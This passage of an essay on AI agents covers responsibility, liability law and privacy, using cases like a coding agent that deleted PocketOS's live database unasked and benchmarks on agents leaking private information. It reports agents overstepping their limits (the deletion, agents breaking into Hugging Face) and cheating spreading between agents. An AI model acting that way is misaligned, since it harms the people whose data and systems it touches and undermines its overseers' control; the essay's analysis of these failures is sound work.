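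A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and can't do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a manager who gives an agent too much access may be responsible for what it deletes a month later.

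Having a person in the loop does not by itself satisfy either condition, since that person might just press a button whenever a light comes on. A system can also meet both conditions with nobody watching, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest a driverless car could in a dedicated lane with signs it can read. An L5 agent that only restarts crashed servers might therefore be under more meaningful control than an L4 agent that sends its user forty requests a day.

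The conditions don't specify whose reasons matter. The traveller may want a comfortable hotel, the employer a cheap one and the client a punctual meeting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals.

### Who was responsible at PocketOS

When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the system failed the tracking test. Everyone involved had strong reasons to keep the data, but the deletion would have gone ahead whether the volume held live bookings or test files. The agent guessed what it was deleting, and Railway's system checked only that the token was valid.

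The tracing test is harder to apply because different people had different parts of the necessary knowledge. Railway's staff were in a position to know that such requests took effect immediately and that the backups were in the same volume. PocketOS knew that a coding agent could read its files but, according to its founder, did not know what the token in one of them could do. Cursor and Anthropic could expect agents to take some destructive actions that nobody asked for, but had no reason to know about this token.

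If tracing requires one person who understood the whole danger, the system failed this test as well. But individual decisions can be traced to people who could have made them differently. Railway could have foreseen that deleting a volume by accident would destroy its backups, whether a person or an agent sent the request. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere. Cursor and Anthropic could have done more to make the agent stop when it lacked the right credentials. Each may deserve some blame, but none deserves all of it. The problem of many hands explains this case without a responsibility gap.

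Some press coverage simplified the story. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) focused on the agent and wrongly described Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Later in the year, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) said the agent had used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, although PocketOS's founder had described a Railway token. Blaming the machine here can draw attention away from the people who decided what it could access, whereas in Elish's cases blaming a person protected the machine's reputation.

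### Whether the agent itself could be responsible

Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models can't be morally responsible. The argument starts from the claim that responsibility requires commitments, meaning that an agent can stand behind what it did, justify it or disown it. A person who lies deliberately can do this, but a person who hurts someone during a seizure expresses no commitment by doing so.

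Keshet then argues that commitments require thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken in the way a person can be. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, which generate text by sampling from a probability distribution. The randomness makes their output vary, but doesn't make it a choice. Responsibility therefore remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

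The weak point is the step from how models work to what they lack. Keshet allows that a physical process could have meaningful thoughts, but offers no test for whether a particular process does. The account of training is also incomplete. It describes models learning to predict human text, with sampling used only afterwards. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. "Predicting text" is therefore too simple a description of how agents learn to act, though this doesn't prove that a model has commitments.

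Keshet responds to papers that attribute agency or moral responsibility to language models, including Boland's *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (2025). The usual argument for doing so is functionalist, meaning it depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. If an agent can weigh reasons, change its plan when someone objects and explain its decisions, a functionalist may see no principled reason to exempt it from responsibility.

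An agent's behaviour alone may not show whether it can be blamed. The PocketOS agent's apparent confession read much like a person taking responsibility, but a model can produce such a text without being committed to it, and may not remember it in its next session. Blaming the agent also has little practical value for now, since only people can change its training and permissions or compensate its victims.

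*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A society could then sanction an agent without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, without anyone having to believe that the ship is guilty. This is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

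Agents with no identifiable owner are a particular concern. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner dies, and then harm someone. A court could seize its money or shut down its software. This would make the agent answerable in a limited sense, but it wouldn't show that the agent deserved blame.

The comparison with ships has limits, because losing a ship is expensive, whereas an owner can copy an agent's software at almost no cost and start again. The sanction would therefore work best against an agent with substantial funds of its own. It would do little against the traveller's agent, which has no money except what it can charge to the traveller's card.

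## Accountability in practice: law, contracts and records of who authorised what

The law decides who pays for many accidents without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. A dairy that sells contaminated milk may have to compensate the people it made ill even if its hygiene was faultless, because it profits from the milk and can spread the cost across its customers. For AI agents, courts and legislatures mostly rely on older law: negligence, the law of principal and agent, and product liability.

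### Negligence and the excuse that the AI did it

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Because this standard is objective, a manager who honestly did their best can still be negligent.

In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy, on another page, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate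 legal entity. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might also have sold the ticket.

California has since banned this kind of excuse by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the ban covers developers, deployers and users. It also addresses Medsker and Virmani's complaint in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that companies can use the word "autonomous" to explain a failure without mentioning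 the people who set the agent's permissions and approved its release.

However, the law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a company could revive much of the same argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, acknowledges that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply negligence to them.

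The outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm, such as a hotel booking in the wrong place, was foreseeable. This helps the claimant, who then does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the old email that led to it.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did, to mean someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. If a human travel agent books a hotel within the client's instructions, the client has to honour the booking. Employers also have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents, including one by Lior (2020) that compares liability for AI with an employer's liability for harm caused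 by employees.

The comparison is weak because an AI agent is not a legal person. A human agent agrees to do the job, owes the principal loyalty, and can be sued for exceeding their authority. If a human travel agent books business class without permission and the client refuses to pay, the airline can claim the money from the travel agent. If software makes the same booking, the airline has to pursue the traveller or a company behind the software, or accept the loss. Employers' liability has a similar problem because it normally requires that the employee did something legally wrong, such as acting negligently, and software has no legal duty to be careful.

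Contract law takes a simpler approach and treats software as a tool people use to make agreements. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. A traveller whose L5 agent buys a non-refundable ticket would therefore probably have to pay for it. The law is less clear when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

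### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

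EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had drafts. Germany's new rules start on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country writes the directive into its law, an injured person there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

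The directive makes it easier to sue over a complicated product. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may try to disprove either presumption, but it can't use its terms and conditions to escape liability to the injured person.

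A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of agents may well use this defence often, because agents are hard to predict. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence.

The directive also covers fewer losses than its broad definition of a product suggests. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. The traveller would get nothing for the €640 hotel, because wasted money alone isn't a listed kind of damage. PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, couldn't have claimed either. But the directive could apply if an agent deleted someone's family photographs.

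Under the directive, liability falls mainly on manufacturers. A company that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model may be liable for it as a component of someone else's agent. A deployer that buys a finished agent is not liable unless it substantially modifies the product. Switching an agent from L4 to L5 in its settings probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer had planned for that option. The organisation that chose the level of autonomy could therefore avoid liability under the directive, although people could still sue it for negligence.

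Under the directive, approval prompts may protect a manufacturer against claims by its own customers but not by anyone else. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. Suppose a user approves a defective agent's command that deletes a stranger's photographs. The manufacturer still owes the stranger full compensation. If the photographs belong to the user, the manufacturer can argue for a reduction because the user should have read the prompt.

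The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence-style claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

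This debate now includes testing, because agents have caused trouble before release. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The product directive would be of little use in such a case, because it doesn't compensate companies and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

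### Duties to oversee agents and name who is in charge

Liability rules apply after something has gone wrong, but the EU's AI Act requires precautions beforehand for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit each system's risks and level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

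An L5 agent whose user has only an emergency switch would probably not comply, because stopping an agent is different from overriding one of its decisions. An L4 agent might formally comply, but given results like those of Anthropic's experiment, a court might doubt that approval prompts alone make oversight effective.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says the changes simplify the law and keep its main provisions. But the delay may make compensation harder to get. Under the product directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, and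 claimants can't rely on a breach of Article 14 until it applies. The traveller's agent falls outside Article 14 in any case, because booking hotels is not a high-risk use.

Singapore also has non-binding guidance for everyday agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. The government launched it in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

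IMDA also wants organisations to decide in advance who does what. Leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams test its defences, and users follow the rules and report problems. In one of the framework's case studies, the consultancy PwC Singapore appoints a "use case owner" for an agent that drafts reports. This person remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring enough human oversight. Naming an owner prevents each team from assuming that another is in charge. But the owner also needs the power to restrict the agent or switch it off. Without that power, the owner becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.

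### Following one payment

To hold anyone accountable, an investigator must be able to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it. Suppose the agent pays €640 for the hotel, and the traveller's employer keeps four kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains | What it can establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A unique digital identity that other systems can verify | That this agent made the payment, not the traveller or another agent |
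| Named owner | The head of corporate travel, listed beside the identifier | Who has to explain the agent's conduct |
| Delegation credential | The traveller's signed permission to pay for this trip, up to €700 per payment, until Friday midnight | Who authorised the payment, and within what limits |
| Action log | The amount, recipient and time, what the approval request showed, and which email the address came from | What happened, in what order and on what information |

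Before the money leaves the account, the payment system checks that the credential is genuine, is still valid and covers €640. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, an agent should never have more authority than the person it acts for. If the traveller may spend only €500 on a hotel, the employer's system should refuse to issue a €700 credential.

When the hotel turns out to be in the wrong place, an investigator can trace the charge to the agent, the agent to the credential and the credential to the traveller. The log shows that the address came from an old email, but it can't prove that the traveller read the approval request. The payment broke no rule, because a spending limit doesn't check whether a hotel is near the client.

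Companies also have to read their logs, which create privacy risks. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent that handles about 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer. A designated reviewer checks a sample of the agent's records every two weeks. A review at that interval is enough to find a recurring error, but probably comes too late to undo a payment.

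Tracing who authorised a payment becomes much harder when the agent delegates work to another agent. Suppose it passes the booking to a hotel agent run by another company. If it shares its own credential, the hotel agent can spend up to €700 at a time, and the records will name the wrong agent. If the hotel agent uses its own credential, the records will identify its operator but not the traveller. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems, which assume a single individual, do not work well when agents create sub-agents.

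It is better for the first agent to issue a new credential that names the hotel agent, allows one payment of up to €640 and links back to the traveller's original permission. Each new credential can be narrower than the last but never broader. But if the first agent gives three booking agents €700 each, the total could reach €2,100 even though every payment stays within the traveller's limit. Preventing this requires a shared running total, which is hard to keep when the agents belong to different companies. IMDA recommends that authority generally not be transferable. That would avoid the problem, but the agent would have to return to the traveller whenever it needed help, adding to the requests the traveller already has to read.

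The hotel agent's operator also holds the log showing why the agent chose that hotel. IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for features such as separate identities for each agent and logs of its tool calls, and to reduce what the agent may do if a supplier can't provide them. This works for suppliers the employer has chosen, but not for a company the agent has only just found.

For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter "liability firebreaks", which stop responsibility from passing down the chain. For example, before the €640 payment, the hotel agent's operator might have to accept liability for whatever follows; otherwise, the decision would return to the traveller.

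### Who should pay

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for it, because whoever receives something, such as a model's suggested action, can refuse to act on it. By the same reasoning, users who accept a tool's terms and conditions take responsibility for using it safely. This fairly describes who could, in theory, have stopped a chain of events. But a traveller whose employer requires an L4 agent never negotiated the terms, and may be unable to tell which of forty requests to refuse. If users had to pay, the cost would fall on people who can do little to reduce the risk.

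The main alternative is strict liability, under which deployers pay for any harm their agent causes, however careful they were. The company described earlier has an L5 agent that makes about two serious errors in 10,000 bookings a year. If each error costs a customer €3,000, the company would owe about €6,000 a year, or €0.60 per booking. It would therefore have a reason to buy any check that halves the errors for less than €0.30 per booking. If the agent saved the company only €0.40 per booking, the company would stop using it, and should, because the agent would be costing customers more than it saved. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care would pay nothing and might keep using the agent at its customers' expense.

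Strict liability can also discourage companies from using agents that are worth using. Suppose an agent makes two serious errors a year, while human clerks would make four, only one of them negligent, and each error costs customers €3,000. If the company is liable for all the agent's errors but only for the clerks' negligent ones, it would owe €6,000 a year with the agent and €3,000 with the clerks. It would then have a financial reason to keep the clerks, even though customers would lose twice as much. Applying strict liability to clerks' errors too would remove this incentive, but it would mean changing the law for ordinary human mistakes.

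Under strict liability, one large claim could bankrupt a small company even if its agent is safer than the people it replaces. Insurance could spread that cost if insurers can estimate how often an agent fails, which would be easier for an agent that only restarts servers than for one that runs an entire inbox. Strict liability may therefore discourage open-ended agents more than narrow ones, which seems reasonable while nobody can measure the risk of the open-ended ones.

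Little evidence yet shows how companies respond to these rules, since California's rule is less than a year old and the EU's new product rules have not taken effect. Strict liability seems most justified when a deployer chose a high level of autonomy and can count the agent's errors. The deployer should be able to recover money from the developer if a defective model caused the harm. Users have a stronger duty to pay at L1, where they order each step, or when they approve an action after a clear warning and with time to think.

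## Privacy: what an agent reads, remembers and passes on

Most of what the traveller's agent finds in the inbox has nothing to do with the trip, and much of it is about other people. The agent has to disclose some information to be useful, since even a hotel booking requires a name and a date. A definition of privacy therefore has to distinguish proper disclosures from improper ones.

### Contextual integrity

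Most research on agents defines privacy by the norms of the setting where information was first shared, an approach that Nissenbaum (2004) called contextual integrity. These norms cover both what people may reveal in that setting and how others may pass it on.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes a flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality. Anyone judging whether a flow is proper has to know all five.

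Suppose the traveller has a heart condition and needs a check-up in Lisbon. The agent can properly send the diagnosis, in confidence, to a physician there. If it sends the same diagnosis, also in confidence, to a loan officer at the traveller's bank, it violates the traveller's privacy, even though only the recipient has changed. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) use the same two recipients in *Loose Lips*. A filter for medical terms would not help, because it would block both messages or neither. Changing the type of information can matter just as much. Zimmer (2005) points out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that a patient properly tells a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary.

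The definition depends on norms that people disagree about. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people judge messages written by agents. Two people judging the same message agreed on whether it leaked something sensitive about 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No agent could satisfy all of these people, and small differences between agents' leakage scores probably mean little.

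Agents also make the relevant setting harder to identify. An instruction like "sort out my Friday" can involve an employer, an airline and a doctor, each with different norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an unsettled debate about whether such cases require revising contextual integrity or only applying it differently. The five features still seem useful because they show what someone would have to find out before judging a message.

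### Reading, remembering and sending

An agent's autonomy affects privacy through what the agent reads for a task, what it keeps between tasks, and what it sends without review. The table shows how these choices tend to pass from the user to the agent as autonomy increases, although designers can set an agent's memory separately from its level of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent reads | What it keeps | What it sends |
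|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (operator) | Sources the user names | What the user tells it to save | Messages the user orders one by one |
| L2 (collaborator) | Sources in a plan the user can revise | Notes both can see | Messages the user can take over and rewrite |
| L3 (consultant) | Sources it picks, with some questions to the user | Notes the user can read and comment on | Messages the user may catch if they are following the work |
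| L4 (approver) | Sources it picks | Whatever seems useful, unless saving needs approval | Anything not on the approval list, and listed messages once the user approves |
| L5 (observer) | Sources it picks | Whatever seems useful | Everything, with no review |

At L4, privacy depends on what the user thought to list. If calendar changes are not on the list, the agent can move a meeting, give "cardiology appointment" as the reason, and reveal the traveller's heart condition to nine colleagues without the traveller's approval. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar disclosure in a pilot test. An agent scheduling a meeting at which a company would dismiss an employee revealed to that employee that the company was secretly investigating them.

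Agents also disclose information without writing a message. An agent that searches for hotels near a heart clinic gives the booking site a clue about the guest's health. Staab and colleagues cite a study by Roh and others in which web agents overshared through clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text. An approval list that covers only emails and payments would miss these disclosures.

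Memory lets an agent use information outside the setting it came from. In March the agent might properly read about the heart condition to book a clinic. If it saves the diagnosis, it could mention it to an airline in September, when the traveller has forgotten that the agent knows. At L1 and L2 the traveller would probably notice the odd sentence in the draft. At L5 they could find it only in the log, after the airline had received it. In the earlier formula for expected harm, a disclosure is nearly always irreversible, because the recipient can't be made to forget it.

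An agent can leak only the information it has access to. An L5 agent that sees only public timetables has nothing private to leak, while an L1 agent with access to a whole inbox can put private information in a draft. In simulated office tasks, *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of sensitive items GPT-5 came across from 1 to 12, along with an equal number of items it needed. GPT-5 then leaked something in more of the tasks and passed on a smaller share of what the recipient needed.

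Longer runs made much less difference. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest and longest fifths of each agent's runs and found that, for most agents, the share of protected information leaked changed by less than 5%. This suggests that working alone for longer doesn't by itself make agents leak a much larger share, though run length is only a rough measure of autonomy. Autonomy matters mainly because nobody reads a message before the agent sends it, and because the agent can send more messages.

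Sharma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They gave small open models the stored memories of fictional people and had pairs of models talk through tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. Leakage rose up to threefold when the conversations grew from one turn to six. Every extra turn was another message to the other model, whereas in many steps of an office task the agent only reads something.

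### How often agents leak

Fu and colleagues built 125 office scenarios. In each one, an agent searched emails, chats and meeting records and then wrote to a boss, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. It would normally find four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't see. The nine models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios.

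Models that passed on more of the needed information also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations partly because it passed on only 53% of what recipients needed. But sharing more of the needed information doesn't fully explain the leaks. Kimi-K2 and Grok-3 both passed on about 95% of it, yet Grok-3 violated privacy in 51% of scenarios and Kimi-K2 in 31%.

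Agents also leaked significantly more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate. This is worrying for employees, because the person who then learns too much about them often has power over their pay and job. Users could make leaks more likely without meaning to. GPT-5 leaked more when the user stressed that it should be thorough, and its violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources to consult. Under this pressure, it also passed on less of the needed information.

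Guo and colleagues tested newer models on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They ran 12 agents, each combining a model with an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The share of tasks in which an agent leaked protected information ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks. Leaks also depended on the framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

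These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to get agents to share too much, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between types of information are probably more informative than the totals. Agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and US social security numbers 29.4% of the time, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. They seem to recognise information that looks secret in any setting much better than information that is private only in some.

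Staab and colleagues tested whole sequences of tasks, which is closer to how people use a personal agent. Their PrivacyBench contains 986 sequences, each with four to eight tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media. Without a special defence, six models completed 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 88.2% of tasks without a leak. If its leaks were independent, it would complete about 47% of six-task sequences without one, and its result across all sequences was only slightly above that, at 52%.

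At least 85% of the leaks happened on tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the hotel is booked will miss most of them.

The two newest benchmarks rank models differently on how carefully they handle private information. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst on AgentCIScope and, without a defence, the best on PrivacyBench. Guo's tempting instructions may explain some of the difference. Gemini models also wrote PrivacyBench and judged its results, which could favour other Gemini models. A company choosing an agent would do better to test it on the company's own kind of work than to rely on either ranking.

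None of these results involve an attacker, and prompt injection could push the rates higher.

### Agents that disclose more around other agents

When one agent leaks private information, others may also become more likely to do so. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, put 2,533 agents on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days. Each agent had a fictional user and about 97 private facts about that person. Only about 1.8% of the agents' replies leaked any of these facts, but the rate was 12.8% when the previous reply had leaked, compared with 1.6% when it hadn't.

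This eightfold difference doesn't prove that agents copied each other, because some communities invited disclosure from everyone. Over 16% of the content in the community for introductions contained a leak, compared with under 2% in technical ones. If 5% of replies were in communities where 16% of replies leak, and the rest were in communities where 1% do, a reply would leak about 8% of the time after a leaking reply and 1.6% after a clean one, even with no copying. Copying is still plausible, especially since cheating spread between agents in Vaid's experiments, but its effect on privacy could be much smaller than eightfold.

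In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents on a frozen copy of the network, often with added posts that made disclosure look normal. Instructing the agents to keep private information private cut the number of posts that leaked it from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. The automated judge may have counted some harmless posts as leaks.

### What defences cost

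Telling an agent to protect privacy is easy but unreliable. When Staab and colleagues tried it on three models, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell.

Their own defence, PrivacyFlow, adds a planning stage before the agent acts. The planner lists each piece of information that the task would send, with where it came from, why someone created it and whom it concerns. It then estimates what each recipient already knows and could work out from the new information. For example, a hospital's debt collector could match a vague phrase such as "medical hardship" to clinical records. The planner can revise the plan to leave out a detail or make it less precise before approving it, blocking it or asking the user.

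| Model | Sequences without a leak, before | After | Average task score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Every model leaked much less with PrivacyFlow, but some became noticeably worse at their tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash took nearly four times as long. The defence also can't guarantee privacy, because the agent carrying out the plan can still see the rest of the user's data and may depart from the plan.

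An agent becomes less autonomous when it has to ask the user. GPT-5.4 asked in 89.4% of steps, which would mean an L5 agent interrupted the user almost as often as an L1 agent. If approved disclosures count as proper, 98.2% of its sequences pass with at least half marks for the tasks. But the "user" was another model, which accepted most of the plans. A tired person might do the same, and careless approvals would then count as successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in only 3.1% of steps, and three quarters of its sequences were still free of leaks, so frequent questions aren't the only way to improve privacy.

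Another approach is to withhold data from the agent. Tamber and colleagues mention AirGapAgent, which filters a user's data before it reaches the assistant. This limits what the agent can access instead of relying on its judgement when it sends something, much as a token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS. Filtering works best for predictable tasks. It is easy to exclude medical records from a hotel booking, but it may be hard to predict which of 10,000 emails the agent will need to sort out a dispute with a supplier.

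### People who never agreed

The traveller's inbox holds the client's new address, a colleague's account of cancer treatment and a sister's messages about her divorce. When the traveller connects the inbox to an agent, the agent can read all of this without the consent of the client, the colleague or the sister.

In one of Guo's test cases, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to update an engineering manager on job applicants, "using the source wording" for anything that affects where a candidate stands. The files include a note that one applicant disclosed a minor criminal conviction from 2017. Compliance staff may see this note, but the manager should receive only the applicant's status and qualifications. An agent running GPT-6 Astra put the conviction in its email to the manager. The applicant could be turned down because of that email, though they didn't choose the agent and may never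 learn it was used.

It's less obvious whether an agent wrongs the sister merely by reading her messages. People already accept spam filters that process every email, and executives have long had assistants who read their post. The comparison with a spam filter seems fair if the agent searches the inbox for a flight number and keeps nothing else, but it fails once the agent remembers the divorce or can act on it.

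Nissenbaum's discussion of cameras in public places suggests another difference. You can see a passer-by who sees you, but you can't see who is watching through a camera. Similarly, the sister knows that the traveller reads her emails, but she can't see which company's model also processes them or what it stores.

The traveller's consent can cover their own information, such as their passport number and seat preferences, if they know who will receive it and why, and can change their mind, but it can't cover the sister's divorce. It may not cover even the traveller's own data if their employer requires them to use the agent and they can't realistically refuse.

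Users also have to give consent before they can know how an agent will use their data. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) criticised the assumption that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree to a website's terms. The assumption is even less realistic for agents. When the traveller connects the inbox, nobody knows which emails the agent will open next month or which companies it will contact. The traveller also cannot foresee what someone could infer from details that seem harmless. A free afternoon every second Thursday and a taxi to a hospital may reveal a course of treatment, though the traveller agreed only to share a calendar and some receipts.

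Asking every correspondent for permission would be impractical and would fill their inboxes. A better default would be for agents to use other people's information only for the purpose they sent it for. The agent could use the client's address to plan the taxi, for example, but not save it to a marketing list. PrivacyFlow goes further. It treats sensitive information about third parties as the most sensitive kind and blocks high-risk disclosures of it, however useful, so a user can't consent on someone else's behalf. This seems right for the job applicant, but a strict block could do harm if, for instance, an agent misjudged the risk and didn't tell the organisers of a school trip about a child's allergy.

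The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects these people unevenly because it doesn't apply to someone who handles data for purely personal purposes. The applicant therefore has a clearer legal claim against the recruiter's employer than the sister has against the traveller, although the law can still apply to the company that supplies the agent.

### When an agent protects privacy

An agent can also spare people from telling someone else things they would rather keep to themselves. Someone who relies on a carer to fill in forms may have to reveal their debts and medical appointments to a person they see every day. With an agent, they could fill in the forms alone. A worker looking for a divorce lawyer might prefer to use an agent rather than ask the assistant who manages their diary. The information still reaches the agent's provider, but many people would mind this less than a colleague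 or relative knowing. The worker would lose this privacy if their employer ran the agent and could read its records.

More autonomy can sometimes protect privacy, because human oversight passes information to the overseer, who may be the wrong person to receive it. If an employer's reviewer has to approve each booking, the approval request may reveal the clinic's name. An agent that books without review would keep the name from the reviewer, but nobody would check what the agent told the clinic.

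Agents might also disclose less than a person in a hurry. To prove that a flight was cancelled, the traveller might forward a whole email thread, including a remark about the heart condition, while an agent could send just the airline's notice. With PrivacyFlow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided leaks in 96.6% of tasks, which may be better than many office workers manage. But these benchmarks don't compare agents with people doing the same tasks, so it isn't known whether delegating makes leaks more or less likely overall. A company could test this by giving staff and agents the same mixed files and counting what each passes on.

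### Logs that record private life

The records that make an agent accountable can also invade privacy. For example, an employer investigating why an agent chose a badly placed hotel might find in the agent's log that it was looking for one near a heart clinic. The employer would then learn about a condition that the traveller had shared with their doctor but not with their employer.

Detailed logs may even preserve information that the agent rightly left out of its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Sharma and colleagues cite work by Green and others showing that this reasoning can expose sensitive information even when the final answer doesn't. If a company stores all the reasoning so that it can explain the agent's conduct later, it also stores any sensitive information in it.

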